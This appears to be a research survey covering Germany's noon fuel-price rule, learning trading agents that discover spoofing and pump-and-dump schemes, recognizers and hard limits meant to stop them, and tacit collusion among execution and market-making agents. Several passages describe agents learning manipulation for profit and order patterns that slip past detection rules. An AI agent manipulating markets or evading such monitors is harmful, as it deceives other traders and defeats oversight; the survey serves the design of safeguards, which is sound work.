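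Both studies point to higher petrol prices, but neither can rule out other causes. The rule applied to every station in Germany at once, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison. They had to assume that margins would have continued on their earlier path without the rule, even though there was an oil crisis at the time. Margins can also widen temporarily without any change in competition if stations are slow to pass on falling wholesale prices.

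The ZEW and DICE study measures posted prices, not what drivers paid. Compared with midnight, the effect on petrol margins was about 5 cents lower at seven in the morning and about 4 cents higher at noon. Drivers who moved their purchases to the morning could have paid less than before, even though the average posted price rose. Justus Haucap, who co-wrote the study, said in September that the prices people pay depend on when they buy and how much.

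Drivers who can't wait for a lower price pay more because of the larger swings. In one example from Rhein-Zeitung's *12-Uhr-Regel*, the average price of diesel in Koblenz rose from 2.13 to 2.38 euros between about eleven o'clock and noon, which would add 12.50 euros to the cost of 50 liters. The motoring club ADAC says that across Germany, the gap between the day's highest and lowest diesel prices was 17 cents in September, wider than before the rule.

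Even if the rule caused the whole increase, that would show little about learning agents, because the rule covers stations that set prices by hand as well as those that use software, and neither study separates them. The earlier German study identified pricing software partly by how often stations changed prices and how quickly they responded to rivals. The noon rule changed both, so researchers would need another way to identify which stations use software.

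### Compliance and the planned price cap

Most stations seem to have followed the rule. dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) describes an analysis by the consumer service Mehr-Tanken, which found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations raised prices at the wrong time between April 1 and May 11. They did so about 17,000 times in total, or fewer than three times a day for every hundred stations analyzed. The analysis ignored increases within half an hour of noon. The association of independent stations blamed the unlawful increases on slow technology rather than intent.

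Data from Schleswig-Holstein support that explanation for many cases. Of 28,000 suspicious price changes there between April and August, about 93 percent happened within half an hour of noon, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch keine Verfahren wegen 12-Uhr-Regel im Norden*. The state had not opened any proceedings by then. Hesse had opened 54. The maximum fine is 100,000 euros, according to dpa-AFX's *Hessen verfolgt gut 10.000 Verdachtsfälle bei 12-Uhr-Tankregel*.

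The rule has few defenders left outside the federal government. In September, Schleswig-Holstein brought a proposal to abolish it before the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, and ADAC also called for its abolition. *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the independent stations in an industry survey did the same. These stations' petrol margins had risen most, but a higher margin per liter does not necessarily mean a higher profit if customers buy mostly in the hours when fuel is cheapest. Haucap said that some stations had changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn such large margins at night.

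The noon rule was still in force in late November, according to Berliner Zeitung's *ADAC-Tipps zum Sparen*. On December 2 the cabinet approved a separate cap on fuel prices, which parliament still has to pass. The cap would be the wholesale price plus a fixed margin and sales tax. It could first apply at noon on January 5, 2027, according to cash.ch's *Deutschland beschliesst Spritpreisdeckel ab Januar*, though Bukold (2026), in *Kabinettsbeschluss*, expects January 6.

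Tomaso Duso, who chairs Germany's Monopolies Commission, expects the cap mainly to limit the price peak after noon. Stations could recover some of the lost revenue by cutting prices more slowly during the afternoon. Bukold expects the same response and thinks the cap will put the noon rule under more political pressure.

The law requires an evaluation of the noon rule after one year. The evaluators may have to separate its effect from those of the war, temporary fuel tax cuts and the price cap.

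### Austria and Western Australia

Austria introduced a very similar noon rule in 2011, but it publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to keep its price low to be listed. Even so, the studies that Jung and colleagues cite found no clear effect on average prices, and a 2014 analysis by Obradovits shows how such a rule can backfire. Because Austria combines limited price increases with pressure to be listed, its results don't show what the noon rule would do alone.

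Western Australia has gone furthest in synchronizing sellers' price changes. Under its FuelWatch program, which began in 2001, all fuel stations change their prices at the same time once a day.

| Rule | Price increases | Price cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany before April 2026 | Any time | Any time |
| Germany since April 2026 | Once a day, at noon | Any time |
| Austria since 2011 | Once a day, at noon | Any time |
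| Western Australia since 2001 | Once a day, all stations together | Once a day, all stations together |

Australia's competition authority and academic economists have argued over FuelWatch for years. Conjeaud and colleagues report that the academic consensus points to higher prices and tacit collusion. They contrast FuelWatch with Germany's more successful price database, which let stations choose when to change prices.

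They also present their simulation as an argument against programs like FuelWatch. The argument is fairly weak for petrol, because stations can see each other's current prices, and agents with that information colluded in the simulation even when they never repriced at the same time. Ending synchronized repricing would help most if the software saw only average prices or ignored competitors altogether.

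### Whether to slow sellers or synchronize them

The best timing for price changes depends on how sellers choose their prices. Sellers that correctly maximize their current profit charge the competitive price when they reprice simultaneously, and more when one can respond to a price that the other can't yet change. Memoryless Q-learning agents, however, reach high prices together only when they reprice simultaneously. A regulator that doesn't know which kind of software sellers use can't tell whether synchronizing price changes will lower prices or raise them.

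A rule could slow sellers' price changes without synchronizing them, for example by letting each seller change its price once a day at its own randomly chosen hour. None of the fuel rules works this way. Such a rule would disrupt coupling, but rivals could still respond to each price for part of the day, so some of the effect that Brown and MacKay describe would remain.

Such a rule would reduce the profits of honest sellers whose costs change quickly. Suppose unit cost in the standard market rises from 1.00 to 1.10 just after both sellers have set their prices. They would normally raise their price from 1.473 to about 1.563. If they have to wait until the next day, each earns about 17 percent less in the meantime than if both had raised their prices immediately. Sellers that expect such delays have a reason to charge more from the start.

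Random hours would also inconvenience drivers, who would have to check prices all day. Under Germany's rule, they at least know that fuel is usually cheapest just before noon.

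## Training a trading agent not to spoof

A trader on an exchange can cancel an order before anyone accepts it. Spoofers abuse this freedom by placing orders they intend to cancel. A learning agent can learn the same sequence of orders without that intention, simply because the sequence earns money.

### How spoofing emerges from ordinary orders

García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, measured how traders in six large Nasdaq stocks react to the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. The book counts as buy-heavy when the best bid has more than twice as many shares behind it as the best ask, and as sell-heavy in the opposite case. The table shows how many market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price, arrived per second in Apple shares in April 2023:

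| Order book | Orders to buy | Orders to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 0.060 | 0.606 |
| Balanced | 0.176 | 0.179 |
| Buy-heavy | 0.525 | 0.058 |

A trader who wants to sell therefore meets buyers three times as often when the book is buy-heavy as when it is balanced, but each buyer takes fewer shares.

García Arenas models a market maker that delegates its trading to a learning agent. The agent can place a small or large order on either side of the book, trade immediately, or do nothing. Its reward is its trading profit minus α*q*², where *q* is the amount of stock it holds and α is its aversion to holding stock. The agent can manipulate the market through a sequence of individually ordinary actions. For example, if it holds two units, it can sell sooner by first placing a large buy order, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then replacing it with a sell order.

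Cancelling the buy order costs nothing, so the main risk is that somebody sells to the agent before it cancels. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) finds almost no downside to spoofing when such a sale is unlikely. The false order also makes the sale less likely, since sellers of Apple shares arrive only a third as often when the order book is buy-heavy as when it is balanced.

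In all six stocks, García Arenas finds a range of α in which an agent that learns its best strategy will manipulate the book. Above a certain α, the agent never manipulates, because the penalty for holding units it bought by accident becomes too large. For an agent that already holds two units, a third adds 5α to the penalty in every period until it sells. A designer could therefore prevent manipulation by raising α, but this can make the agent a worse market maker. If α is high enough, the agent sells its stock at once with a market order and pays the spread that market makers normally earn.

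### What makes spoofing pay

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues studied the incentive to spoof in 2015 with a much simpler model. A trader moves through a small grid of portfolios toward a target, and a shortage of sellers blocks one square. Each move incurs a penalty of 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. From one starting point, an honest trader needs four moves to reach the target by going around the blocked square, while a spoofer can shift the blockage and get there in two.

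Raising the cost of every spoofing action from 1 to 4.53 made honest trading optimal everywhere. If the trader receives 1 in every period after reaching the target, the honest route is worth about 12.58, while spoofing once at a cost of *c* and then making one honest move is worth 17.10 − *c*. The honest route is therefore better when *c* exceeds 4.52.

Making spoofing unreliable worked less well. Even when spoofing shifted the blockage only one time in ten, it was still among the best actions in some positions.

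This model assumes that every spoof is fined. If an authority caught only one spoof in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large to keep the expected fine the same. Cartea (2020) likewise describes a trader who weighs the gains from spoofing against the expected fine and spoofs less as that fine rises.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that the 2015 model can't show whether an agent would discover spoofing on its own, because the model's list of actions already includes manipulative buying and selling.

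### Byrd's simulated exchange

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave an agent only ordinary actions and observed what it learned. The simulated exchange had 1,000 traders that relied on their own valuations of a stock and 10 fast traders that read the order book to predict the next price movement. The learning agent had the fastest connection.

The agent uses Q-learning. Its state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owns stock, whether the current price is good for buying or selling, and whether it has unfilled orders. It can buy immediately, bid slightly below the current price, refresh that bid, cancel its orders, sell everything it owns, or do nothing. Its reward is the gain or loss when it sells, minus a small fee for every message it sends to the exchange.

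The agent can spoof using only these actions. It can buy stock, place more bids just below the market, and wait for the fast traders to push the price up. It then sells the stock and cancels the bids.

To recognize this behavior, Byrd first wrote a program that spoofs deliberately and ran it alongside the other traders. Byrd cut each trader's record into sequences of 20 orders and cancellations, about 2.6 million in all, of which 3.2 percent came from the spoofer. A neural network learned to score each sequence from 0 to 1, where 1 means spoofing. Its only inputs were whether each step was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. The network missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms on roughly 520,000 sequences it had not trained on.

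### Two ways to use the score

Byrd's first method, reward shaping, reduces the profit that the agent learns from. If *r* is the profit from a sale and Θ is the score of the agent's last 20 steps, the agent receives

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta).$$

A sale that earns $1,000 with a score of 0.8 therefore counts as $200. This reduction can't turn a profitable sale into a loss, whereas a fine or CURB's penalty on pricing agents can.

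The second method, action reranking, changes how the agent chooses its actions. Normally it picks each action with a probability proportional to *e*^Q, where Q is the action's estimated value. Byrd multiplies Q by 1 − Θ, where Θ is now the score the sequence would have if the agent took that action next. Suppose bidding has a value of 2 and doing nothing has a value of 1. The agent would normally bid 73 percent of the time. With reranking, it bids 31 percent of the time if bidding would raise the score to 0.9 and doing nothing would leave it at zero.

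Reranking discourages spoofing but does not rule it out. Even with a score of 1, the agent in this example would still bid 27 percent of the time. The formula also makes suspicious actions more likely when their values are negative, since a score of 0.9 raises a value of −1 to −0.1. This may have mattered little in Byrd's market, where spoofing was so profitable, but a designer reusing the method should correct it.

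### What happened to spoofing and profit

The agents trained for ten simulated days before Byrd measured their results on further days. Profits are daily averages in dollars.

| Agent | Average score | Agent's profit | Profit of traders that read the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest strategy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing strategy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
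| Learner that can only buy immediately, sell or do nothing | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner with reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

The unconstrained learner discovered spoofing without being told about it. Comparing it with the two guided learners isolates the effect of the constraint, because all three had the same information and actions. Guidance lowered the average score by 90 to 94 percent and profit by 65 to 68 percent. The profit figure is rough because the unconstrained learner's profit varied from about $24,000 to $121,000 depending on the size of its bids.

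Most of the lost profit had come from deceiving other traders, so it isn't a legitimate cost of the constraint. It is harder to tell how much an honest trader would lose. Even the most restrictive set of actions wouldn't reduce the profit of the hand-written honest strategy, which needs only immediate purchases and sales, but a market maker couldn't operate with those alone.

The guided agents' profits are suspiciously high, about 50 times those of the learner that could not spoof. The traders that read the order book, which are the ones spoofing deceives, lost nearly 50 times as much to the guided agents as to that learner, and more than half as much as they lost to the hand-written spoofer. The guided agents may have found a legitimate use for resting bids, or they may have learned a milder form of manipulation that the recognizer misses.

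Byrd's results can't settle this, because Byrd used the same recognizer to guide the training and to measure the outcome. Byrd acknowledges that the conclusion depends on the recognizer's accuracy. A better test would score the trained agents with a second recognizer trained on a different spoofer, or count how often the agents cancel their bids just after selling.

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) prove in *TradeGauntlet* that this problem arises in a simple case. Suppose a control rejects any order that would bring a trader's resting orders on one side to more than twice the normal volume at the best price, and an alarm for large combined orders sounds only at three times the normal volume. The alarm can never sound, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence about the trader's behavior.

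### Manipulation that a recognizer hasn't seen

A recognizer trained on one hand-written spoofer can't be expected to flag a different kind of manipulation. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated market where its own trades move the price. Within 500 practice rounds, it learned a pump-and-dump scheme, buying steadily for 20 steps and selling everything in the last one. In their main example, 20 small purchases together move the price about 15 times as far as one sale of the same total size. The scheme was profitable at moderate volatility but showed no detectable profit when prices were very noisy. It involves no cancelled orders, so neither a spoofing recognizer nor a limit on cancellations would stop it.

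Manipulation can also involve more than one agent. In Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas's simulations in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, two market makers that learned together sometimes profited from each other's spoofing. A recognizer given only one agent's orders could fail to flag the agent that benefits. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) examines manipulation through language, which an agent's order history wouldn't reveal either.

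Manipulation may also be designed to evade detection. An automated search by Nandi and colleagues found order patterns that moved the price in the trader's favor without triggering their hand-written detection rules, although the patterns still lost money overall. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 test sessions with these patterns, but its training examples came from the same family.

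One alternative is to judge orders by their likely effect instead of their resemblance to past cases. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) predicts price movements on cryptocurrency exchanges from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. A detector built this way could flag an order likely to move the price even if the pattern is new. It would still have to distinguish a deceptive order from a large honest one.

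### Honest traders cancel too

Cancellations alone are poor evidence of manipulation. By García Arenas's figures, traders cancelled between 74 and 89 limit orders for every 100 they placed when the order books of the six Nasdaq stocks were balanced. A market maker has to replace its quotes whenever the price moves, and after a sale it may cancel its old bid and place a new one, which looks a lot like the end of a spoof.

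*Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) gives an innocent explanation for another common pattern. A trader who needs to buy may first place a limit order in the hope of a better price, then cancel it and buy at the market price if nobody accepts it in time. Byrd's recognizer could distinguish this from spoofing, because the trader cancels and buys on the same side of the book, whereas a spoofer cancels on one side after trading on the other.

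But Byrd's market had no conventional market makers quoting on both sides, so the 36 false alarms are weak evidence of how the recognizer would treat such traders. Distinguishing orders from cancellations was almost enough by itself to identify the spoofer, which suggests that few honest traders in the simulation cancelled in a similar way. Nandi and colleagues' simulation did include honest market makers, and the learned detector wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large market maker and none of 400 by other honest traders. An agent trained with such a detector would learn to avoid some legitimate market making.

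### A penalty or a hard limit

When a rule is easy to write down, enforcing it directly works better than penalizing violations. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) compared the two approaches for agents that manage portfolios under limits on what they may hold. Agents without constraints broke the limits on 96 to 98 percent of days, and an agent with a penalty in its reward broke them on 33 percent. A more elaborate method of constrained learning reduced this to 4.8 percent, even after the researchers removed the safeguards used in training. A simple fixed rule always kept the portfolio within the limits and earned a better return for its risk than any of the constrained learners.

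Spoofing is harder to define than a portfolio limit, so a hard limit has to target something related to it, such as how soon a trader may cancel. A minimum time before cancelling would expose a false order to the risk of a real trade. The arrival rates for Apple give a rough idea of how long it would have to be. Suppose a spoofer's buy order keeps the book buy-heavy while the spoofer tries to sell:

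| Minimum time | Chance that a buyer arrives | Chance that a seller arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 41% | 6% |
| 5 seconds | 93% | 25% |
| 30 seconds | Almost 100% | 82% |

The last column overstates the spoofer's risk, because other traders' bids may be ahead of the false one. With a five-second minimum, the spoofer would very probably find a buyer, and at least three times in four would not have to buy anything. The minimum would probably have to be tens of seconds to seriously deter spoofing.

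That is a long time for an honest market maker. Suppose it offers to buy at 99.99 and sell at 100.01, and news then raises the stock's value to 100.10. If it can't withdraw its offer to sell, it loses 9 cents on every share it sells, as much as it earns on nine ordinary trades. Market makers would widen their spreads to protect themselves, making trading more expensive for everybody. Wider spreads could also bring back some of the incentive to manipulate, since García Arenas finds that manipulation becomes less attractive as the spread narrows.

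None of these studies tests a minimum time before cancellation on a learning agent. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), a simulation of fast and slow traders, sudden crashes disappeared when traders rarely cancelled orders, so slower cancellation might have other benefits. A rule would also have to cover orders that expire automatically because, as García Arenas notes, they can have the same effect as cancelled ones.

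Nandi and colleagues measured how much other hard limits reduce market makers' trading. One limit blocks new orders when a trader has cancelled more than 90 percent of its recent ones. Another caps the total size of a trader's resting orders on each side of the book. With the cap set at twice the normal volume at the best price, the two limits together reduced a large market maker's trading by 9 percent. The cap alone did not reduce that market maker's trading, but it reduced a more patient market maker's volume by 31 percent. A cap set at the normal volume almost entirely stopped both from trading.

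The benefits also varied. The looser cap removed at most about 44 percent of simulated manipulators' gains from moving the price, and in one setting none. The stricter cap removed between half and two-thirds of them.

Language models may not need the same restraints as agents that learn from profit. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions in which two of Anthropic's Claude models traded under ordinary instructions. The only alerts came when a model accidentally traded with its own orders. The limits prevented this but also reduced completed two-sided trades by about 15 percent for the stronger model, Sonnet 5.5. These models had not trained on profits in that market, so the result doesn't contradict Byrd's.

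A designer could combine the approaches by setting a hard limit on conduct that is easy to define, such as trading with oneself, and using a recognizer for sequences of actions that are suspicious only as a whole.

### Tests and the problem of intent

Brokers have begun to let customers' AI agents place and cancel orders, so the firms that supply or supervise these agents need to know what to test. EU rules already require investment firms to check that their trading algorithms don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. The US brokerage regulator, FINRA, has said existing obligations apply to generative AI, and it recommends testing by people who did not write the code. According to Nandi and colleagues, US rules on checking orders before they reach the market don't set specific caps on order size or limits on cancellation.

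US commodity trading law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, and official guidance excludes trading that is merely reckless. Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require the use of several recognizers, covering different kinds of misconduct, as evidence of a good-faith effort to prevent it.

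García Arenas offers a measurable substitute for intent. An examiner can calculate the agent's expected future earnings if somebody accepts its large order and if nobody does. If the agent expects to earn more when nobody accepts the order, it benefits from the order failing to trade, which is characteristic of spoofing. This calculation is straightforward for an agent with a table of values.

The same test exposes a gap in the US definition. Agents with little aversion to holding stock sometimes do better when the large order trades, because the excess of buy orders in the book lets them resell quickly at a profit. Their orders mislead other traders in the same way, but an authority would struggle to show that the agents intended to cancel them.

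## Execution and market-making agents that share profits

Trading agents can profit at other traders' expense even when they intend to fill every order they place. Researchers have looked for this in two tasks, execution and market making. An execution agent sells or buys a large position in small pieces, trying not to move the price against itself. A market-making agent, or dealer, quotes buying and selling prices and earns the spread between them.

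### What collusion means in each task

Suppose two funds each have to sell 100 shares of the same $10 stock within ten periods. If they sell *V* shares between them in a period, they receive

$$\text{sale price} = S - 0.002\,V,$$

where *S* is the market price at the start of the period. The market price then falls by 0.001*V* and stays down. A seller's cost is the difference between $1,000 and what it actually receives. The formulas give these costs:

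| How the funds sell | Cost to fund 1 | Cost to fund 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell 10 shares per period | $13.0 | $13.0 |
| Fund 1 sells evenly, fund 2 chooses its best schedule without buying shares back | $15.4 | $11.7 |
| Both follow the competitive schedule | $13.7 | $13.7 |

A fund that rushes sells most of its shares before the price has fallen far and leaves the slower fund to sell at lower prices, so each has a reason to sell early. On the competitive schedule, each fund sells about 19 shares in the first period and 4 in the last. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2024) proves that selling evenly minimizes the two sellers' combined cost in a game of this kind. Collusion here means that the sellers' costs are below the competitive benchmark, at the expense of the buyers of the shares.

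For dealers, the competitive benchmark is the spread at which they break even. Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, calculate this spread for customers who know what an asset is worth and always trade. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 98 and 102, customers buy when it is above 100, and the asset is then worth 101 on average. Competing dealers therefore sell at 101 and, by the same reasoning, buy at 99. If the range widens to between 96 and 104, the break-even spread doubles from 2 to 4. All the dealers widen their quotes together, and a test based only on prices could wrongly flag this as collusion.

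### What execution agents need to remember

*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, May 2026) varied what two selling agents could use while they sold. The agents that could react during a sale used neural networks to estimate the value of each possible trade. The researchers trained ten pairs of each type and tested each pair on 500 sales.

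| What the agent can use during the sale | Cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it fixes its schedule in advance | At the competitive benchmark |
| The time, its own remaining shares and the current price | Close to the benchmark |
| The same, with a network that gives the price more weight | Mostly close to the benchmark |
| The same as the second row, plus earlier prices and its own earlier trades | Below the benchmark for both sellers in many pairs |

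The agents with memory sold more slowly than the competitive schedule called for but faster than an even schedule would have. They still matched neither schedule after their training increased from 10,000 practice sales to as many as 60,000.

A memory limit therefore seems to work here, as it did for many pricing agents, but partly because the agents without memory did not use information they had. In this simulation the price hardly moves unless the agents trade. If it has fallen from $10.00 to $9.95, they have sold 50 shares between them, so an agent that has sold 20 could infer that its rival has sold 30. Memory adds only the timing of those sales. Koulouris and Campajola examined one of the agents without memory and found that the current price had almost no influence on its estimates, though a more capable learner might use the price.

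Lillo and Macrì's agents had already reached costs below the competitive benchmark without memory. One likely reason is that their random exploratory trades were centered on the even pace, which built the cooperative schedule into the training. Koulouris and Campajola spread the random trades over all possible quantities. They also made the sellers trade simultaneously, whereas Lillo and Macrì's sellers traded one after the other in random order.

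One weakness of the May result is that the agents' reward included an extra charge for large trades that the benchmark leaves out. By a rough calculation, two sellers that competed perfectly under that reward would have costs of about $13.3, already below the benchmark of $13.7. Agents without memory had the same reward and stayed near $13.7, so memory clearly made a difference, but it may have helped the agents learn to compete under their actual reward rather than to cooperate.

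### Whether the agents punish fast selling

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), the follow-up published in October, avoids this problem. It drops the extra charge and uses a benchmark for sellers that can react to each other. It also switches to a learning method that can choose any quantity. Both sellers' costs were below the benchmark in all ten pairs.

To test whether punishment kept the agents selling slowly, the researchers first looked for a profitable way to cheat. They averaged the schedules of all ten pairs and trained a new agent against a seller that always followed this average. In every run, the new agent learned to reduce its cost. In the original pairs, the researchers then forced one agent to make the first trade of the cheating plan and let it go back to its own strategy.

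The other agent could detect the change only through the price. It sold slightly more than usual in periods two to five, which lowered the price while the cheater still had shares to sell. In every pair, whichever agent cheated, this cost the cheater more than it had gained from the early trade.

This is stronger evidence of collusion than low costs alone. It closely resembles the forced price cuts in the 2020 pricing experiment and has some of the same gaps. The researchers tested only the first trade of the cheating plan against an agent that could respond. They have not tested the execution agents against a rival that plans ahead, and most of the audited Q-learning pairs failed to deter such a rival. They also did not force an agent to sell too slowly at first, which would show whether its partner reacts to any surprise or only to cheating.

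The response was also tiny, less than about a tenth of a share per period on a position of 100. Under the price formula, it could have cost the cheater only a few cents on shares worth $1,000. Koulouris and Campajola report that punishment outweighed the gain in all 10,000 test cases, but prices had almost no random movement, so the 500 tests of each pair are nearly identical. The evidence is effectively ten pairs tested in two roles.

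The punishing agent's average cost was about the same as if it had ignored the cheating, but the researchers found other schedules that would have cost it less and hurt the cheater less. They take this as a sign of punishment, though it could also mean that the agent had not learned its best response to an unusual first trade.

### Dealers with different incentives

A designer could also change dealers' rewards. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, compared dealers rewarded for their own profit with dealers rewarded for their rival's losses. The dealers see the market price, the time and their own cash and inventory, but nothing about each other. All of them train with a penalty on either their own or their rival's inventory. The dealer with the tighter quote tends to get more of the incoming orders.

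The table shows one profit-seeking dealer, B1, alone and with different partners. The basic version of the suppressing dealer receives the negative of its rival's reward.

| Dealers in the market | Average spread | Profits | Shares of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 alone | 4.19 | 437 | almost 100% |
| B1 and a copy of itself | 4.24 | 219 and 223 | 50% and 50% |
| B1 and a suppressing dealer | 3.65 | 105 and 234 | 24% and 76% |
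| B1 and a hybrid dealer | 4.28 | 215 and 219 | 47% and 53% |

The hybrid dealer chooses how to divide weight between its own profit and its rival's losses. It put about 70 percent of the weight on its own profit and left the spread almost unchanged.

Wang and colleagues find no evidence of collusion, mainly because B1 and another profit-seeking dealer quoted different prices and earned different profits. That conclusion is less reassuring given the second row of the table, where two copies of B1 quoted a slightly wider spread than one did alone. Together they earned about the same profit as the single dealer, so customers did not benefit from the second one. The two copies' quotes nearly matched 47 percent of the time.

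That isn't proof of collusion either, because B1 had learned against a different, fixed dealer, so the two copies had no chance to learn to compete or cooperate with each other. The researchers suggest that their dealers didn't collude because they couldn't influence the market price. But dealers can collude on the spread without moving that price, and Guarino and colleagues' realized-payoff dealers kept spreads wide without moving it.

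The suppressing dealer did help customers. They paid a trade-weighted average of about 1.64 away from the market price, compared with 2.12 when two copies of B1 competed. The suppressing dealer also earned about as much as a copy of B1 in its place, so a firm would not necessarily lose by using one. But it took three-quarters of the trades, and a dealer rewarded for its rival's losses might drive that rival out of the market. The experiment doesn't show what the remaining dealer would then charge.

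### A shared interest in rising prices

Dealers and their customers can also have a common interest. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market maker and a market taker, each representing one whole side of a market. The taker decides how much to buy or sell, and the maker decides how far each trade moves the price. Both hold cash and shares and want to maximize the value of their holdings at the current price.

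Suppose the maker holds 60 shares and the taker 40. If a trade raises the price by $1, the maker's holdings gain $60 and the taker's gain $40. Both therefore prefer a market in which purchases raise the price a lot and sales lower it very little. They would disagree about the price only if they cared about doing better than each other.

Let φ be the probability that the taker buys, *x* the proportion by which a purchase raises the price, and *y* the proportion by which a sale lowers it. The price drifts away from the asset's underlying value at an average rate per round of

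$$\mu = \varphi\ln(1+x) + (1-\varphi)\ln(1-y).$$

If purchases and sales are equally likely, and a purchase raises the price by 2 percent while a sale lowers it by 1 percent, the price rises by about 0.5 percent per round on average. After 100 rounds it would typically be more than 60 percent too high.

Foscari and colleagues prove that agents using a common learning method, which adjusts their strategies step by step toward higher gains, reach this kind of overpricing in finite time if the noise in their learning meets certain conditions. Capping the discount factor would not help, because agents that care only about the next round have the same incentive as those that maximize long-run wealth. Examining dealing profits would not help either, because the model assumes that the maker earns nothing on average from the trades themselves.

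The gains are mostly unrealized, since the two sides together could not sell all their shares at the inflated price. The model also leaves out outside investors who would sell an overpriced asset. Foscari and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and don't predict that real prices will rise without limit. Still, the result suggests caution about rewarding trading agents for the market value of their holdings. A designer could instead value the holdings at the asset's estimated worth, but errors in that estimate would distort trading, much as a wrong cost estimate distorts prices.

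In markets where every position has an equal and opposite one, such as prediction markets, the common interest disappears, because total holdings are zero.

### Steering orders toward tighter quotes

An exchange usually can't inspect or change dealers' software, but it may be able to decide which dealer receives an order. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, simulated a venue that divides 20 customer orders among ten learning dealers at each step. Each dealer chooses how far from the reference price to quote. This distance, the half-spread, ranges from one to seven ticks (a tick is the smallest price step). Normally every dealer gets an equal share of the orders whatever it quotes. In about one step in five, the venue sends up to half of the orders to the tightest quotes, and it announces this in advance.

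The venue tries to intervene when wide spreads are hard to justify by risk, judging by recent price movements. To test whether this timing helps, Wu and colleagues compared it with interventions of the same strengths at random times. They let the dealers adapt to each rule and repeated the comparison with 20 separately trained groups of dealers. These are the average half-spreads that customers paid, in ticks:

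| Market conditions | Random timing | Timing aimed at low risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6.347 | 6.307 | −0.040 |
| High risk | 6.309 | 6.440 | +0.131 |
| All | 6.342 | 6.351 | +0.009 |

Customers' costs at low-risk times fell in all 20 groups, but by less than 1 percent, and their costs at high-risk times rose because the venue intervened less often then. Overall, customers paid slightly more. The targeted timing is worthwhile only for a venue that gives costs at low-risk times at least 1.38 times the weight of costs at high-risk times. In four of five variations of the market, including one with 20 dealers, average costs fell slightly instead.

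The link between a dealer's quote and the orders it received mattered more than the timing of the announced intervention. Low-risk costs rose by 0.224 ticks when the venue gave each dealer the orders that another dealer's quote had attracted, and by 0.034 ticks when the announced intervention was the previous step's instead of the current one.

These dealers do not seem to have colluded through threats. Wu and colleagues briefly forced one dealer to undercut the others. Quotes usually widened again within ten steps, but the rivals didn't tighten theirs, and the dealer lost no later orders. When the venue isn't intervening, its default rule gives a dealer a tenth of the orders however wide it quotes, so the dealer has no reason to quote tightly. That rule is enough to explain the wide spreads.

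The small effect of the interventions is harder to explain. Under the venue's formula, a dealer that quoted six ticks against nine rivals at seven would receive between 36 and 48 percent of the orders during an intervention and earn at least three times its usual revenue. Yet average quotes stayed above six. The dealers may not have discovered how profitable undercutting had become, because they had only 96 practice sessions to adapt and most of their original strategy was frozen. When Wu and colleagues let dealers retrain completely with one learning method, the benefit of targeted timing was larger, about 0.11 ticks, but much less certain. In those runs, the interventions themselves also lowered low-risk costs, by more than the improved timing did.

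### Noise, inventory and the value of liquidity

Random price movements should make it harder for traders to police each other than for two petrol stations that post their prices. Suppose the $10 stock normally moves by about 3 cents between periods. If a rival sells five more shares than expected, the price falls by an extra half cent, which an agent would struggle to notice. Koulouris and Campajola tested punishment only with almost no random movement, and they suggest studying larger movements in future work.

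High profits can survive noise for other reasons. Lillo and Macrì's agents kept their costs below the benchmark at several levels of volatility. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes work by Dou and co-authors on agents that trade on private information and learn to trade less aggressively, which makes prices less informative. Threats of punishment sustained this behavior only when prices were not too efficient and differences in information were not too large. Shared mistakes in learning sustained it even in efficient markets, so a constraint aimed only at punishment would miss much of the problem.

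Unlike the simulated shops, a dealer that has just bought a large position may lose money before it can sell, so it needs a wider spread when prices are volatile. In Wu and colleagues' market, break-even costs accounted for about 40 percent of the spread in high-risk conditions and almost none of it in low-risk ones. A fixed cap on spreads would hurt dealers most when their costs were highest. Dealers also ran up much larger inventory penalties when the venue kept constant pressure on them to compete by steering orders at every step.

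A no-regret requirement may transfer better, because it allows wider spreads when risk rises. Onger and Foscari prove that if dealers use algorithms with a guarantee closely related to low swap regret, their average quotes approach the break-even level as the tick size shrinks. The proof assumes some regularity in how the asset's value varies. Lillo and Macrì also cite work in which collusion among market-making algorithms depends on the tick size, so an exchange might reduce collusion by allowing smaller ticks.

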